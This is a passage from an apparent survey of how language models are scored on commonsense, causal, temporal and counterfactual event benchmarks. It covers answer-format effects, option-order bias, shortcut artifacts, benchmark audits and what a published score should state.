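An overridden statement can also keep influencing a model when general knowledge plays no part. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) gave nine models short texts in which a meeting is on Thursday and a correction moves it to Monday. In eight of the models, the first statement raised the odds of "Thursday" relative to "Monday" by a factor of about 1.8 to 10, compared with a text in which a dinner, not the meeting, was on Thursday. A model could still give the right day despite this shift in probability.

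A TimeTravel prompt that includes the whole old story contains both the old and the new second sentence, so a similar pull might add to the copying. This pull is unlikely to be the main cause in the fine-tuned models, because Llama's BLEU score on these prompts rose from 34 to 81 after it trained on the human rewrites.

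## How the answer format changes the score

The top-scoring system on TimeTravel depends on whether BLEU or a model judge does the scoring. Multiple-choice scores also depend on how the model is tested and scored, even though every item has one gold answer. Showing a model all the options at once raised SocialIQA scores by up to 24 points, and changing the scoring formula can matter just as much.

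### Several wordings of one answer

A language model splits probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "bathtub" and "whirlpool bath". Holtzman and colleagues call this surface-form competition. In one of their examples, the question is which North American nation has the most people. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" scores higher when the other option is written as "U.S. of A.", a rare form of the country's name.

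Their ratio score corrects for how common each option's wording is. The table gives results for the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters), tested without worked examples. In the "No context" column, the model is given only a short neutral string before each option.

| Test | Chance | No context | Summed | Length-normalised | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 50% | 56.0% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
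| Story Cloze | 50% | 51.9% | 79.3% | 83.1% | 84.0% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The ratio gives the highest scores on COPA and Story Cloze. In 2017, it helped Schwartz and colleagues' much smaller model even more, raising its Story Cloze score from 55% to 67.7%. But on HellaSwag, it scores almost 24 points lower than length normalisation.

Holtzman and colleagues explain that many of HellaSwag's wrong endings are on topic but strange in themselves. An ending's probability without the context is therefore a useful clue, which the 43.5% score without context supports, and the ratio divides it out. If HellaSwag is supposed to test whether an ending follows from its context, the 77.2% probably includes some credit for spotting odd sentences. The ratio may overcorrect, since it penalises a sensible ending for being likely even without the context.

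To remove the competition altogether, the researchers reversed COPA. The usual version compares the probabilities a model assigns to two reasons after "The bar closed because". The reversed version compares the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so", which keeps the scored words the same for both options. In the usual version, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowers the log-probability of the reason from about −16 to −20, making it roughly 55 times less probable. In the reversed version, the log-probability of "the bar closed" is about −12 with either time.

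The researchers conclude that competition is the main reason the plain sum does worse than the ratio. The overall scores are less convincing than the example. The largest GPT-3 scored 83.6% on the reversed items, slightly below the plain sum's 85.2% on the originals. Of the eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, four scored higher on the reversed items than with the plain sum on the originals, three scored lower and one scored the same. The reversed sentences are less natural, as the researchers note. This could hide some of the benefit of removing competition, and it makes it hard to tell how much of the ratio's advantage comes from that.

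### Option order and option letters

In the joint-options format, the letters can affect which answer a model chooses. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give the example of a question about what type of energy a radiator gives off. The small model Phi-3-mini answers A when "heat" is listed as A, but it still answers A when the researchers move "heat" to B, then C, then D. A single run in the original order would count this item as correct.

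One study tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, including HellaSwag, and rotated the options so that each one appeared once at every letter. On tests with at least three options, accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 points depending on which letter held the right answer. About 15% of model pairs switched order in the ranking from one rotation to another.

An overall measure of letter bias combines how often a model changes its answer when the options are reordered with how strongly its answers to those items favour certain letters. In an invented example, two models both choose A on 31% of four-option items and each other letter on 23%. The first model changes its answer on 40% of items, and 40% of its answers to those items are A. The second changes its answer on only 10% of items, but 85% of its answers to those items are A. Both models get the same overall bias, although the order of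 the options affects four times as many of the first model's answers.

Ok and colleagues compared two ways to reduce the effect of a model's preference for certain answer letters. The first estimates how much the model favours each letter and divides that preference out. The second repeats each question with the options reversed and multiplies each option's two probabilities.

| Method | Accuracy range across letters | Model pairs that change places | Change in accuracy | Change in items always answered with the same wrong option |
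|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | | |
| Divide out letter preference | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Combine with reversed order | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| Both | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

Reversing the order doubles the number of runs and makes answers steadier, but many of the newly steady answers are wrong.

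More accurate models change their answers less, partly for an arithmetical reason. An item whose answer changes must produce at least one wrong answer across the rotations, so:

share of items that change ≤ number of options × (1 − accuracy)

A model with 98% accuracy on a four-option test can change its answer on at most 8% of items when the options are shuffled. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options in law school admission questions changed leading models' answers on 0.5% to 6.2% of items and small models' answers on 25% to 30%. Neither group's accuracy changed significantly, so much of the small models' switching was probably noise.

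*Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes an older study that found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% when the answer options were reordered. It also describes a 2026 experiment that could detect position bias only when a model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Option order should therefore hardly matter for current models on COPA, where Claude 3 Opus already scored 99%. It could still matter for the SocialIQA scores in *Olmo 3*, because those base models saw all the options and mostly scored between 76% and 87%.

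### Answering from the options alone

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open models on HellaSwag, ARC (school science questions) and MMLU (questions on 57 academic subjects), showing them only the answer options after a few worked examples in the same form. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common letter. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) ran a similar test on 12 newer models without worked examples. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on the options.

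| Test | Chance | Model | Accuracy from options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | Llama 2 70B, prompted | 58.5% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 93% |
| ARC | 25% | GPT-5, prompted | 55.7% |
| MMLU | 25% | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 41% |

Small models had done worse than chance on GoldenSwag, the cleaned part of HellaSwag, when they were not given the context. The 93% shows that the answer options still contain strong clues, which those models had not used.

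In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) found the same weakness in a filtered exam for Ukrainian judges. After Ovcharov removed the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually guess without the question, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128, below the 25% chance level. GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5%.

A model can score above chance without seeing the question just by favoring one letter. In Ovcharov's tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% this way because it answered A on 92% of items, and A was the most common right answer. To correct for this, Ovcharov placed the right answer at each letter in turn, so that a model that ignores the content of the options averages exactly 25%. After this correction, only four of 18 models scored more than about three points above chance.

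When a model scores above chance without seeing the question, researchers usually take it as a sign of artifacts, but the model may also have inferred the question from the answer options. For example, a SocialIQA item about Alex has the options "mop up", "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat", which are enough to suggest that someone has spilled food.

In the 2024 study, Llama 2 70B wrote a question to fit each set of ARC options and then answered it. The researchers examined 50 cases in which it chose the right option and 50 in which it did not. The model's question had the same meaning as the original in about 18 of the correct cases and none of the others. The researchers also tested prompts with blank or identical options, which a model could answer only from memory, and found almost no sign that the models had memorised the answers.

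The 2025 study examined the reasoning that newer models wrote before answering. When this reasoning included a guess at the missing ARC question, the guess matched the original in 83% of cases where the final answer was right and 9% where it was wrong. Shallow tactics, such as choosing the "messiest" number, were more common in wrong answers. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that answering correctly without the question is not always a flaw.

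Their evidence is better for ARC than for tests about everyday events. Written reasoning may not describe how a model chose its answer. A model that guesses the right question will also usually get the right answer, so the gap between 83% and 9% does not measure how many right answers came from guessing the question. Neither analysis of guessed questions covers HellaSwag. Artifacts are the more likely explanation there, because a language model wrote the wrong endings and fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught a 4-billion-parameter model to reconstruct most of the missing contexts.

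A good reconstruction of a question from its answer options can still miss the relation the question is supposed to test. Alex's options reveal the spill, but not whether the question is about what she did before it or what she will do next.

### Free answers and their costs

If the model never sees the options, it can't use clues in them. Chandak and colleagues checked how well different formats measure free answers on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can verify. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, multiple-choice results agreed with the correctness of the model's free answers at only 0.26, mostly because the model picked right answers that it could not produce on its own. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that compared each free answer with a reference answer reached 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer but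 0.72 without it.

On other benchmarks, answer matching changed the ranking of several models and cost no more to run than multiple choice. When an everyday question has several good answers, evaluators can record more than one, as Toroghi and colleagues do in CommonWhy, but people have to collect and check those answers.

Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024), in *Every Answer Matters*, compare a model's answers with the whole range of human ones. They took 101 questions about everyday scenes, such as what tool someone uses to put cheese on a pizza, and collected 100 human answers to each. After grouping answers with the same meaning, they measure how far the model's distribution is from the human one:

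divergence = sum over groups of p(human) × log [p(human) / p(model)]

Suppose that 50% of people say the purpose of boiling water is cooking, 40% say making tea and 10% say killing germs. A model that gives these answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time has a divergence of about 0.05. A model that says "cooking" 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has a divergence of about 1.37. Both models would probably get full marks on a multiple-choice item with "cooking" as its gold answer.

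On the 46 test questions, another sample of people scored 0.06 (lower is better), GPT-4 scored 0.66 to 0.68, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.61 to 0.67. This gap may not mean that the models lacked common sense, because a model that has learned all three reasons for boiling water but always gives the most likely one would also score badly. The human answers came only from English speakers in the United States, so a model could also score worse for giving answers that are common elsewhere.

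Collecting 100 answers at 15 cents each costs $15 per question. Grouping them by hand can take another ten minutes, while the automatic scorer takes about 50 seconds. Its scores correlate at 0.73 with scores based on human grouping and matching. But the correlation is only about 0.2 when a model gives all the right answers in the right order of frequency and gets only the exact proportions wrong, so small score differences between good models mean little.

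### How often items are faulty

Most published scores still come from items with listed answer options, so the quality of those items matters. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to audit up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. They looked for exact copies online, shortcuts in the options, and violations of 19 rules that educators use for writing exams.

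Under this definition, an item has a shortcut if models choose the right option without seeing the question and also fail to guess what the question was. The second condition excludes items that models answer by reconstructing the question. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, it reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. However, the audit found copies of 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so the models may have remembered some of the questions instead of working them out.

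The definition also does not correct for lucky guesses. The audit takes a majority vote of three models. If all three guessed at random on items with three options, at least two would be right about 26% of the time, or 33% if their guesses always agreed. The reported shortcut rate for SocialIQA is 23%, so lucky guesses alone could explain it. The same calculation gives 16% to 25% for HellaSwag, which has four options, and its reported rate is higher, at 31%.

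Every HellaSwag item in the sample violated at least two writing rules, partly because the items are unfinished passages, which cannot satisfy a rule that an item should ask a clear question. On SocialIQA, ten models averaged 97% on items with fewer than two violations and 79% on the rest. Some of that difference could be because ambiguous situations are harder to judge and to write about clearly.

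Removing items with two or more violations from all 12 benchmarks moved Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first. Removing the same number of items at random changed the ranking less. Removing items with online copies or shortcuts did not change the ranking.

Repairing a benchmark can also introduce new problems. In the audit, GoldenSwag reduced the share of items with several correct answers from 18% to 4%, but grammatical mismatches between the context and the options rose from 68% to 79%. These rates are approximate. The best judges agreed with people on about 82% of decisions about shortcuts and writing errors, and on 71% of decisions about online copies. Always answering "no flaw" would have been right on 74% of the writing decisions.

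### How a check can fail

An audit is also a program, and a fault in it can produce believable numbers. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe the faults in their own audit of five safety benchmarks with two open models. They edited the items and measured whether scores changed when they should. Several things went wrong:

- One edit changed the option labels, but the scoring program built its own prompt and never used the new labels. The model would have appeared perfectly stable.
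- A program that searched written replies for an answer could read only 44% of one model's replies to TruthfulQA. It counted the rest as wrong.
- The program that loaded TruthfulQA always listed the correct answers first, and one model scored 100%.
- While repairing another fault, the researchers introduced a scorer that looked for answers only among the 50 most probable tokens. On most items neither answer was there, so the scorer chose the same default every time, and rewording the items had no effect.

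They also found that they had calculated uncertainty incorrectly and that one measure could not distinguish a poor benchmark from a fair model. The second problem applies to event tests too. A model should keep its answer when an item is only reworded but change it when a new fact makes another answer more plausible, so a single measure of how often answers change would not separate good behaviour from bad.

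Li and colleagues propose six checks for audits, including inspecting the exact input that the scorer reads and testing every repair. None of their ten results could have passed all six, because two of the checks were still only proposals. This is one case study and doesn't estimate how common such faults are, but it is a reason to confirm that an experiment actually changed the order of the options before concluding that order has no effect.

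### What a published score should state

Two scores on the same benchmark are comparable only if readers can check that the settings match. A published score should therefore state:

- the exact model release, whether it has had instruction training, and the sampling settings;
- the version and part of the dataset, the number of items, and any items removed;
- the full prompt, including worked examples and any instruction to reason first;
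- whether the model sees all the options, and in which order or orders;
- the scoring formula, with the unit of length (tokens, characters or bytes) or the neutral string it uses;
- how the evaluator extracts answers from written replies, and how many replies were unreadable;
- for free answers, the reference answers, the model that compares them, and its agreement with people;
- the chance level, the margin of error, and the score without the context under the same settings.

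Holtzman and colleagues provide most of this information for GPT-3's 77.2% on HellaSwag, including the model, the formula, and the use of the development set without worked examples. But their score without context, 43.5%, comes from summed probabilities, while the 77.2% is length-normalised, so subtracting one from the other would not show how much the context helped.

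## Comparing causal, temporal, counterfactual and intention scores

Scores for different event relations are even harder to compare than scores from different answer formats, because each relation usually has its own dataset, number of options and sometimes metric. *EVEVAL* (Tao et al., 2023) at least kept the models constant, testing ChatGPT and three open models on the same eight datasets. It concluded that the models reasoned well about causes and intentions but less well about time and counterfactuals. Later benchmarks that keep more conditions constant support the finding about counterfactuals better than the one about time.

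### Correcting for guessing

Seven of the eight datasets use accuracy as their metric. One of these, HardSim, tests whether a model recognises similar events described in different words. Given "They begin negotiations", the model has to choose "People start talks" over "They begin career", although only the wrong option shares words with the original.

The table shows ChatGPT's accuracy with zero and eight worked examples in the prompt. Rescaled scores again run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy.

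| Dataset | Options | No examples | Rescaled | Eight examples | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTFit | 2 | 91.43% | 0.83 | 95.08% | 0.90 |
| Story Cloze | 2 | 89.85% | 0.80 | 95.88% | 0.92 |
| e-CARE | 2 | 78.28% | 0.57 | 82.36% | 0.65 |
| HardSim | 2 | 65.44% | 0.31 | 75.33% | 0.51 |
| SocialIQA, "want" questions | 3 | 64.80% | 0.47 | 69.68% | 0.55 |
| TRACIE | 2 | 54.60% | 0.09 | 65.00% | 0.30 |
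| MCNC | 5 | 32.70% | 0.16 | 40.50% | 0.26 |

Without examples, rescaling moves SocialIQA ahead of HardSim and drops TRACIE behind MCNC into last place, although TRACIE's raw accuracy is 22 points higher than MCNC's. TRACIE's rescaled score of 0.09 is still too high, because always picking the more common answer scores 64.1%, which ChatGPT needed eight examples to match.

Rescaling corrects for the number of options but not for how plausible the wrong ones are. In one e-CARE item, a man devotes himself to journalism, and the wrong option is that he became fatter. A few more wrong options like that would raise the score even if the model knew no more about causes. The difference between 0.57 on e-CARE and 0.47 on SocialIQA is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT understood causes better than what people want.

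Tao and colleagues conclude from the much larger gap between Story Cloze and MCNC that models predict events better with more context. The gap remains after rescaling, so the number of options doesn't explain it. But MCNC's events are also badly garbled. One item lists "Canada fish out" and "Canada slapped the fee", and the correct answer is that Canada conducts a review. A fairer test of context would vary how much of the same story the model sees.

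### Causes and intentions in EVEVAL

Tao and colleagues judged how well the models handled each relation partly by comparing them with fine-tuned systems. ChatGPT narrowly beat the best fine-tuned system on e-CARE (78.28% against 78.00%) but was 26 points behind on TRACIE. These gaps depend on how much a system can gain from each training set. The systems fine-tuned on TRACIE had learned from its uneven labels, an advantage ChatGPT didn't have.

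The evidence on intentions is weaker. On SocialIQA, ChatGPT scored almost eight points below a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and only BLOOMZ, at 76.71%, scored above it. BLOOMZ is the open model BLOOM with further training on xP3, a collection of task datasets in many languages. BLOOM scored 37.73%, so the extra training added 39 points. If xP3 includes SocialIQA, which a reader would need to check before using BLOOMZ's result as evidence about intentions, the result is closer to a fine-tuned score than a zero-shot one. The questions also cover only wants, not motivations.

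The evidence on counterfactuals is weaker still because it comes from BLEU scores on TimeTravel. ChatGPT scored 1.72 and BLOOM 17.99, although BLOOM did worse than ChatGPT on all seven other datasets. Eight examples raised ChatGPT's score to 25.17. The examples showed that a good answer keeps most of the original ending's wording, which BLEU rewards, but they can hardly have improved ChatGPT's grasp of counterfactuals much.

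Examples also helped on every other dataset. After rescaling, the largest gains were about 0.2, on TRACIE and HardSim. Tao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT learned event knowledge and logic from the examples, but I think the examples mostly clarified the task, since eight stories contain little new knowledge about time. GPT-3.5 often gives the same answer to two opposite TRACIE statements, and a few examples with different answers could make it do so less often.

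### Asking for an event or for a relation

e-CARE and TRACIE also ask for different things. In e-CARE, the model gets a relation and chooses an event, while in TRACIE it gets two events and judges whether a relation holds between them. The second task could be harder for any relation. The 2024 benchmark by Tao and colleagues, called EV², separates the two by asking both kinds of question about the same graphs of events.

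They built it in four steps:

1. They took short chains of general event types, such as "exercise" and "getting tired", from an existing knowledge graph, with links for cause, time order and hierarchy.
2. GPT-4 turned each chain into a story about particular people and places, which gave 1,600 pairs of general and particular graphs.
3. Eight annotators discarded the graphs that were too flawed to fix, leaving 491 pairs.
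4. Ten annotators corrected the events and relations, and chose and edited distractors from 15 candidates that GPT-4 had drafted.

In one story, John clears his Saturday morning, goes jogging by the river, gets tired and sits down on a bench. An event question names one event and a relation, and the model picks the other event from four options. A relation question names two events, and the model picks the relation between them from three options, such as "causes", "is the result of" and "no obvious causal relationship".

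On the stories, GPT-4 scored 68.43% on event questions and 63.81% on relation questions. The relation questions have fewer options, which makes them easier to guess, and rescaling to account for this widens the gap to 0.58 against 0.46. The table gives results by relation, with averages over the seven of 11 models that scored above 40% on event questions.

| | Chance | Time | Cause | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
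| Event questions, average | 25% | 50.1% | 68.7% | 61.2% |
| Event questions, GPT-4 | 25% | 62.1% | 69.3% | 75.3% |
| Relation questions, average | 33% | 43.3% | 58.4% | 52.2% |
| Relation questions, GPT-4 | 33% | 52.2% | 67.1% | 70.4% |

Temporal questions have the lowest score in every row, and all the questions in a row have the same number of options. After rescaling, the average causal score is higher than the average temporal score by 0.25 on event questions and 0.23 on relation questions. The gap would be 0.43 if causal event questions were compared with temporal relation questions, as *EVEVAL* in effect did with e-CARE and TRACIE. Mixing the two tasks can therefore make the gap between causal and temporal scores look almost twice as large.

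GPT-4's percentages imply that there were only 124 event questions about time and 290 about causes, so its seven-point gap between the two could be due to chance. Its 15-point gap on relation questions is too large to be due to chance.

The way EV² labels relations may explain some of the remaining difference. EV² used rules to label the relation between events several links apart. For example, if A causes B and B causes C, the rules label the relation between A and C "before", not "causes". Many of the longer chains therefore became questions about time, which may be harder because they take more steps. Annotators could correct the labels afterwards. The paper doesn't compare relations at equal chain lengths.

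Another limitation is that GPT-4 helped draft the items, which may make the stories easier for it than for other models. The researchers acknowledge this possibility for a separate test, in which models had to name the general type of each event. GPT-4 answered 73% of the event questions correctly, GPT-4o 66%, and the other three models at most 23%. The stories also consist of events that are typical according to GPT-4, so they may contain fewer surprises than stories written by people. In a check of 100 samples, people judged 91% correct and 92% dependent on the context.

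When the prompt included the general event types and their relations, which describe how a type of scene usually runs, GPT-4's score on event questions rose from 68.43% to 72.51%. Almost all of the gain was on causal questions, where the score rose from 69.3% to 75.9%. The score on temporal questions fell slightly, from 62.1% to 61.3%.

### Time order in newer benchmarks

Gong, Zheng and Hu (2025) also report that time is the hardest relation in *EventRelBench*, a benchmark of about 35,000 questions, mostly based on news and Wikipedia articles in which people had already labelled the events. It covers time, causes, hierarchy and coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same event). The table gives accuracy when models are shown a few worked examples and use a chain of thought, with rescaled scores in brackets.

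| Model | Time, 4 options | Cause, 2 options | Hierarchy, 2 options | Coreference, 2 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.8% (0.14) | 74.2% (0.48) | 38.9% (−0.22) | 69.1% (0.38) |
| ERNIE-3.5 | 38.6% (0.18) | 69.1% (0.38) | 20.4% (−0.59) | 67.1% (0.34) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 32.2% (0.10) | 61.3% (0.23) | 40.3% (−0.19) | 70.2% (0.40) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.8% (0.08) | 61.2% (0.22) | 57.0% (0.14) | 55.1% (0.10) |

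After rescaling, the models still score much lower on time than on causes, but time is no longer the worst relation for three of the four, because they score below chance on hierarchy. ERNIE's 20.4% on these two-option questions is too low to come from guessing alone, which would get about half of them right. The model may have mixed up which event was supposed to be part of the other, or strongly favored one answer.

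Gong and colleagues attribute the low scores on time questions to difficulty with long contexts. That conflicts with their finding that models did better with whole documents than with single sentences. The time questions also include "equal" and "vague" as options, so a model also has to recognize when the text leaves the order open.

None of these models is a reasoning model like o1. *PIPER* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, on items from TRACIE and e-CARE. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 on TRACIE and 85.8 on e-CARE, and QwQ scored 73.8 and 83.4. These scores average exact matches with word overlap, which makes little difference for one-word answers. After rescaling, DeepSeek-R1's gap between the two datasets is 0.22, less than half of ChatGPT's 0.47 in 2023. But DeepSeek-R1 is still about 23 points below the human score of 98% on TRACIE, and six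 points below the human score on e-CARE.

The more recent *From Single- to Cross-Document* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces MiGUE-Bench, which is based on Chinese news. In both the temporal and the causal questions, the model chooses the relation between two events from four options. The events come from one article or from two different articles. In a separate task with 150 items, the model orders at least three events twice, first by when they started and then by when they ended.

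| Model | Time, one article | Cause, one article | Time, two articles | Cause, two articles | Order of starts | Order of ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 66.0% | 63.7% | 67.9% | 64.1% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.7% | 63.0% | 79.7% | 55.7% | 66.2% | 37.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.0% | 67.8% | 77.8% | 70.5% | 87.4% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.0% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 62.9% | 82.1% | 63.0% |
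| Qwen3-Max | 69.7% | 60.4% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 44.4% | 19.9% |

These models did about as well on time as on causes, or better, and Gemini did much better on time when the events came from different articles. Wen and colleagues suggest that a second article may add clues about dates, whereas two accounts of the same event can make its causes less clear.

The choice of questions may have narrowed the gap within one article. It favoured pairs of events that models such as GPT-4o had got wrong, which would remove easy causal questions if those were originally more common. Language models also produced the first labels. Where three models disagreed, a stronger one such as Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the final label, which may have raised Claude's scores. People then reviewed every item but may have kept some debatable labels.

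The ordering task shows a clearer weakness. As TRACIE would suggest, most models were worse at ordering events by when they ended than by when they started. Gemini's and Qwen's scores fell by about half, but GPT-5.2-Pro did almost equally well on both. Newer models have since replaced all five, and the strongest may do better. On this evidence, leading models no longer have a general weakness with "before" and "after", but they still differ in how well they estimate when events end.

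### Counterfactuals about the same text

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests counterfactuals better than TimeTravel's BLEU scores do. Each of its 4,145 passages has three questions with five options each. The first question is about a cause or effect in the text, the second about what would happen after a new action (an intervention), and the third about what would have happened if something had been different.

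In the medical example, a blocked artery has reduced the blood supply to a patient's heart. The questions are what caused the reduced supply, what opening the artery would achieve, and whether detecting the blockage earlier would have limited the damage.

| | Cause in the text | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
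| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.2% | 78.2% | 62.1% |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 21 points between the first and third questions, while people's fell by five. Both questions use the same passage, number of options and metric, so the drop is much better evidence of a weakness on counterfactuals than ChatGPT's 1.72 BLEU. Familiarity with the causal links is also unlikely to explain the drop, because the researchers kept only pairs of events that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Qwen model all labelled unrelated without the passage.

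The questions still differ in how much of the answer is already in the passage. For the first kind, the gold answer is an event that people had marked in the passage, so a model can answer many of these questions by finding the right sentence. For the other two, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an outcome that the passage does not state, and human editors corrected it.

This difference also affects the distractors, some of which are "unfounded", meaning that nobody can infer them from the passage. Gemini 3 Flash chose an unfounded distractor in 29% of its errors on causes in the text and 51% of its errors on counterfactuals. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the model stops relying on the passage. But every counterfactual outcome goes beyond what the passage reports, so it is harder to tell a reasonable inference from an unfounded one. The high human score suggests that this problem affects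 a minority of items.

In a small follow-up experiment, the researchers repeated the relevant parts of the passage separately in the prompt. This raised accuracy by 4.6 points on counterfactuals and by 3 points on causes in the text. Overlooking evidence therefore explains some of the errors, but most of the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of question remained.

### Chains of thought across event tasks

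In *METER*, chain-of-thought prompting had mixed effects on counterfactual scores, although counterfactual questions seem to need more reasoning steps than questions about familiar causes. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 62.1% to 67.4% but lowered GPT-4o's from 67.4% to 66.2%. Worked examples without written reasoning helped Llama more, raising its score to 70.8%.

In *EVEVAL*, adding "Let's think step by step" lowered ChatGPT's accuracy on five of the seven multiple-choice or true-or-false datasets. The losses ranged from about two points on Story Cloze to almost ten on DTFit, and the gains on HardSim and SocialIQA were at most two points.

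On e-CARE, the fair comparison shows that accuracy fell 5.5 points with a chain of thought, from 78.28% to 72.75%. The 78.28% was scored without worked examples, and the chain-of-thought prompt apparently had none either. Tao and colleagues list 82.36% as the accuracy without a chain of thought, which makes the loss 9.6 points, but that score came from a prompt with eight examples.

One published error shows how reasoning can lead a model to a wrong answer. On the item about the journalist, ChatGPT wrote that nothing in the text showed he had mastered a new language and that journalism has no direct link to weight gain, so it concluded that neither option was right. That would be sensible if the item asked whether either effect follows from the text, but it only asks which one is more plausible.

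Scoring can also make a chain of thought look harmful. Lu and colleagues report that it usually didn't help, and that GPT-4o's average on their four causal datasets fell from 73.8 to 68.9 when it used one. The whole drop came from the one dataset with free answers, where GPT-4o's score fell from 46.2 to 21.6. On the other three, where it chose an option or judged a statement, its scores rose by 0.7 to 3 points. The free-answer score measures overlap with a recorded answer, so longer or reworded answers lose points even when they are correct.
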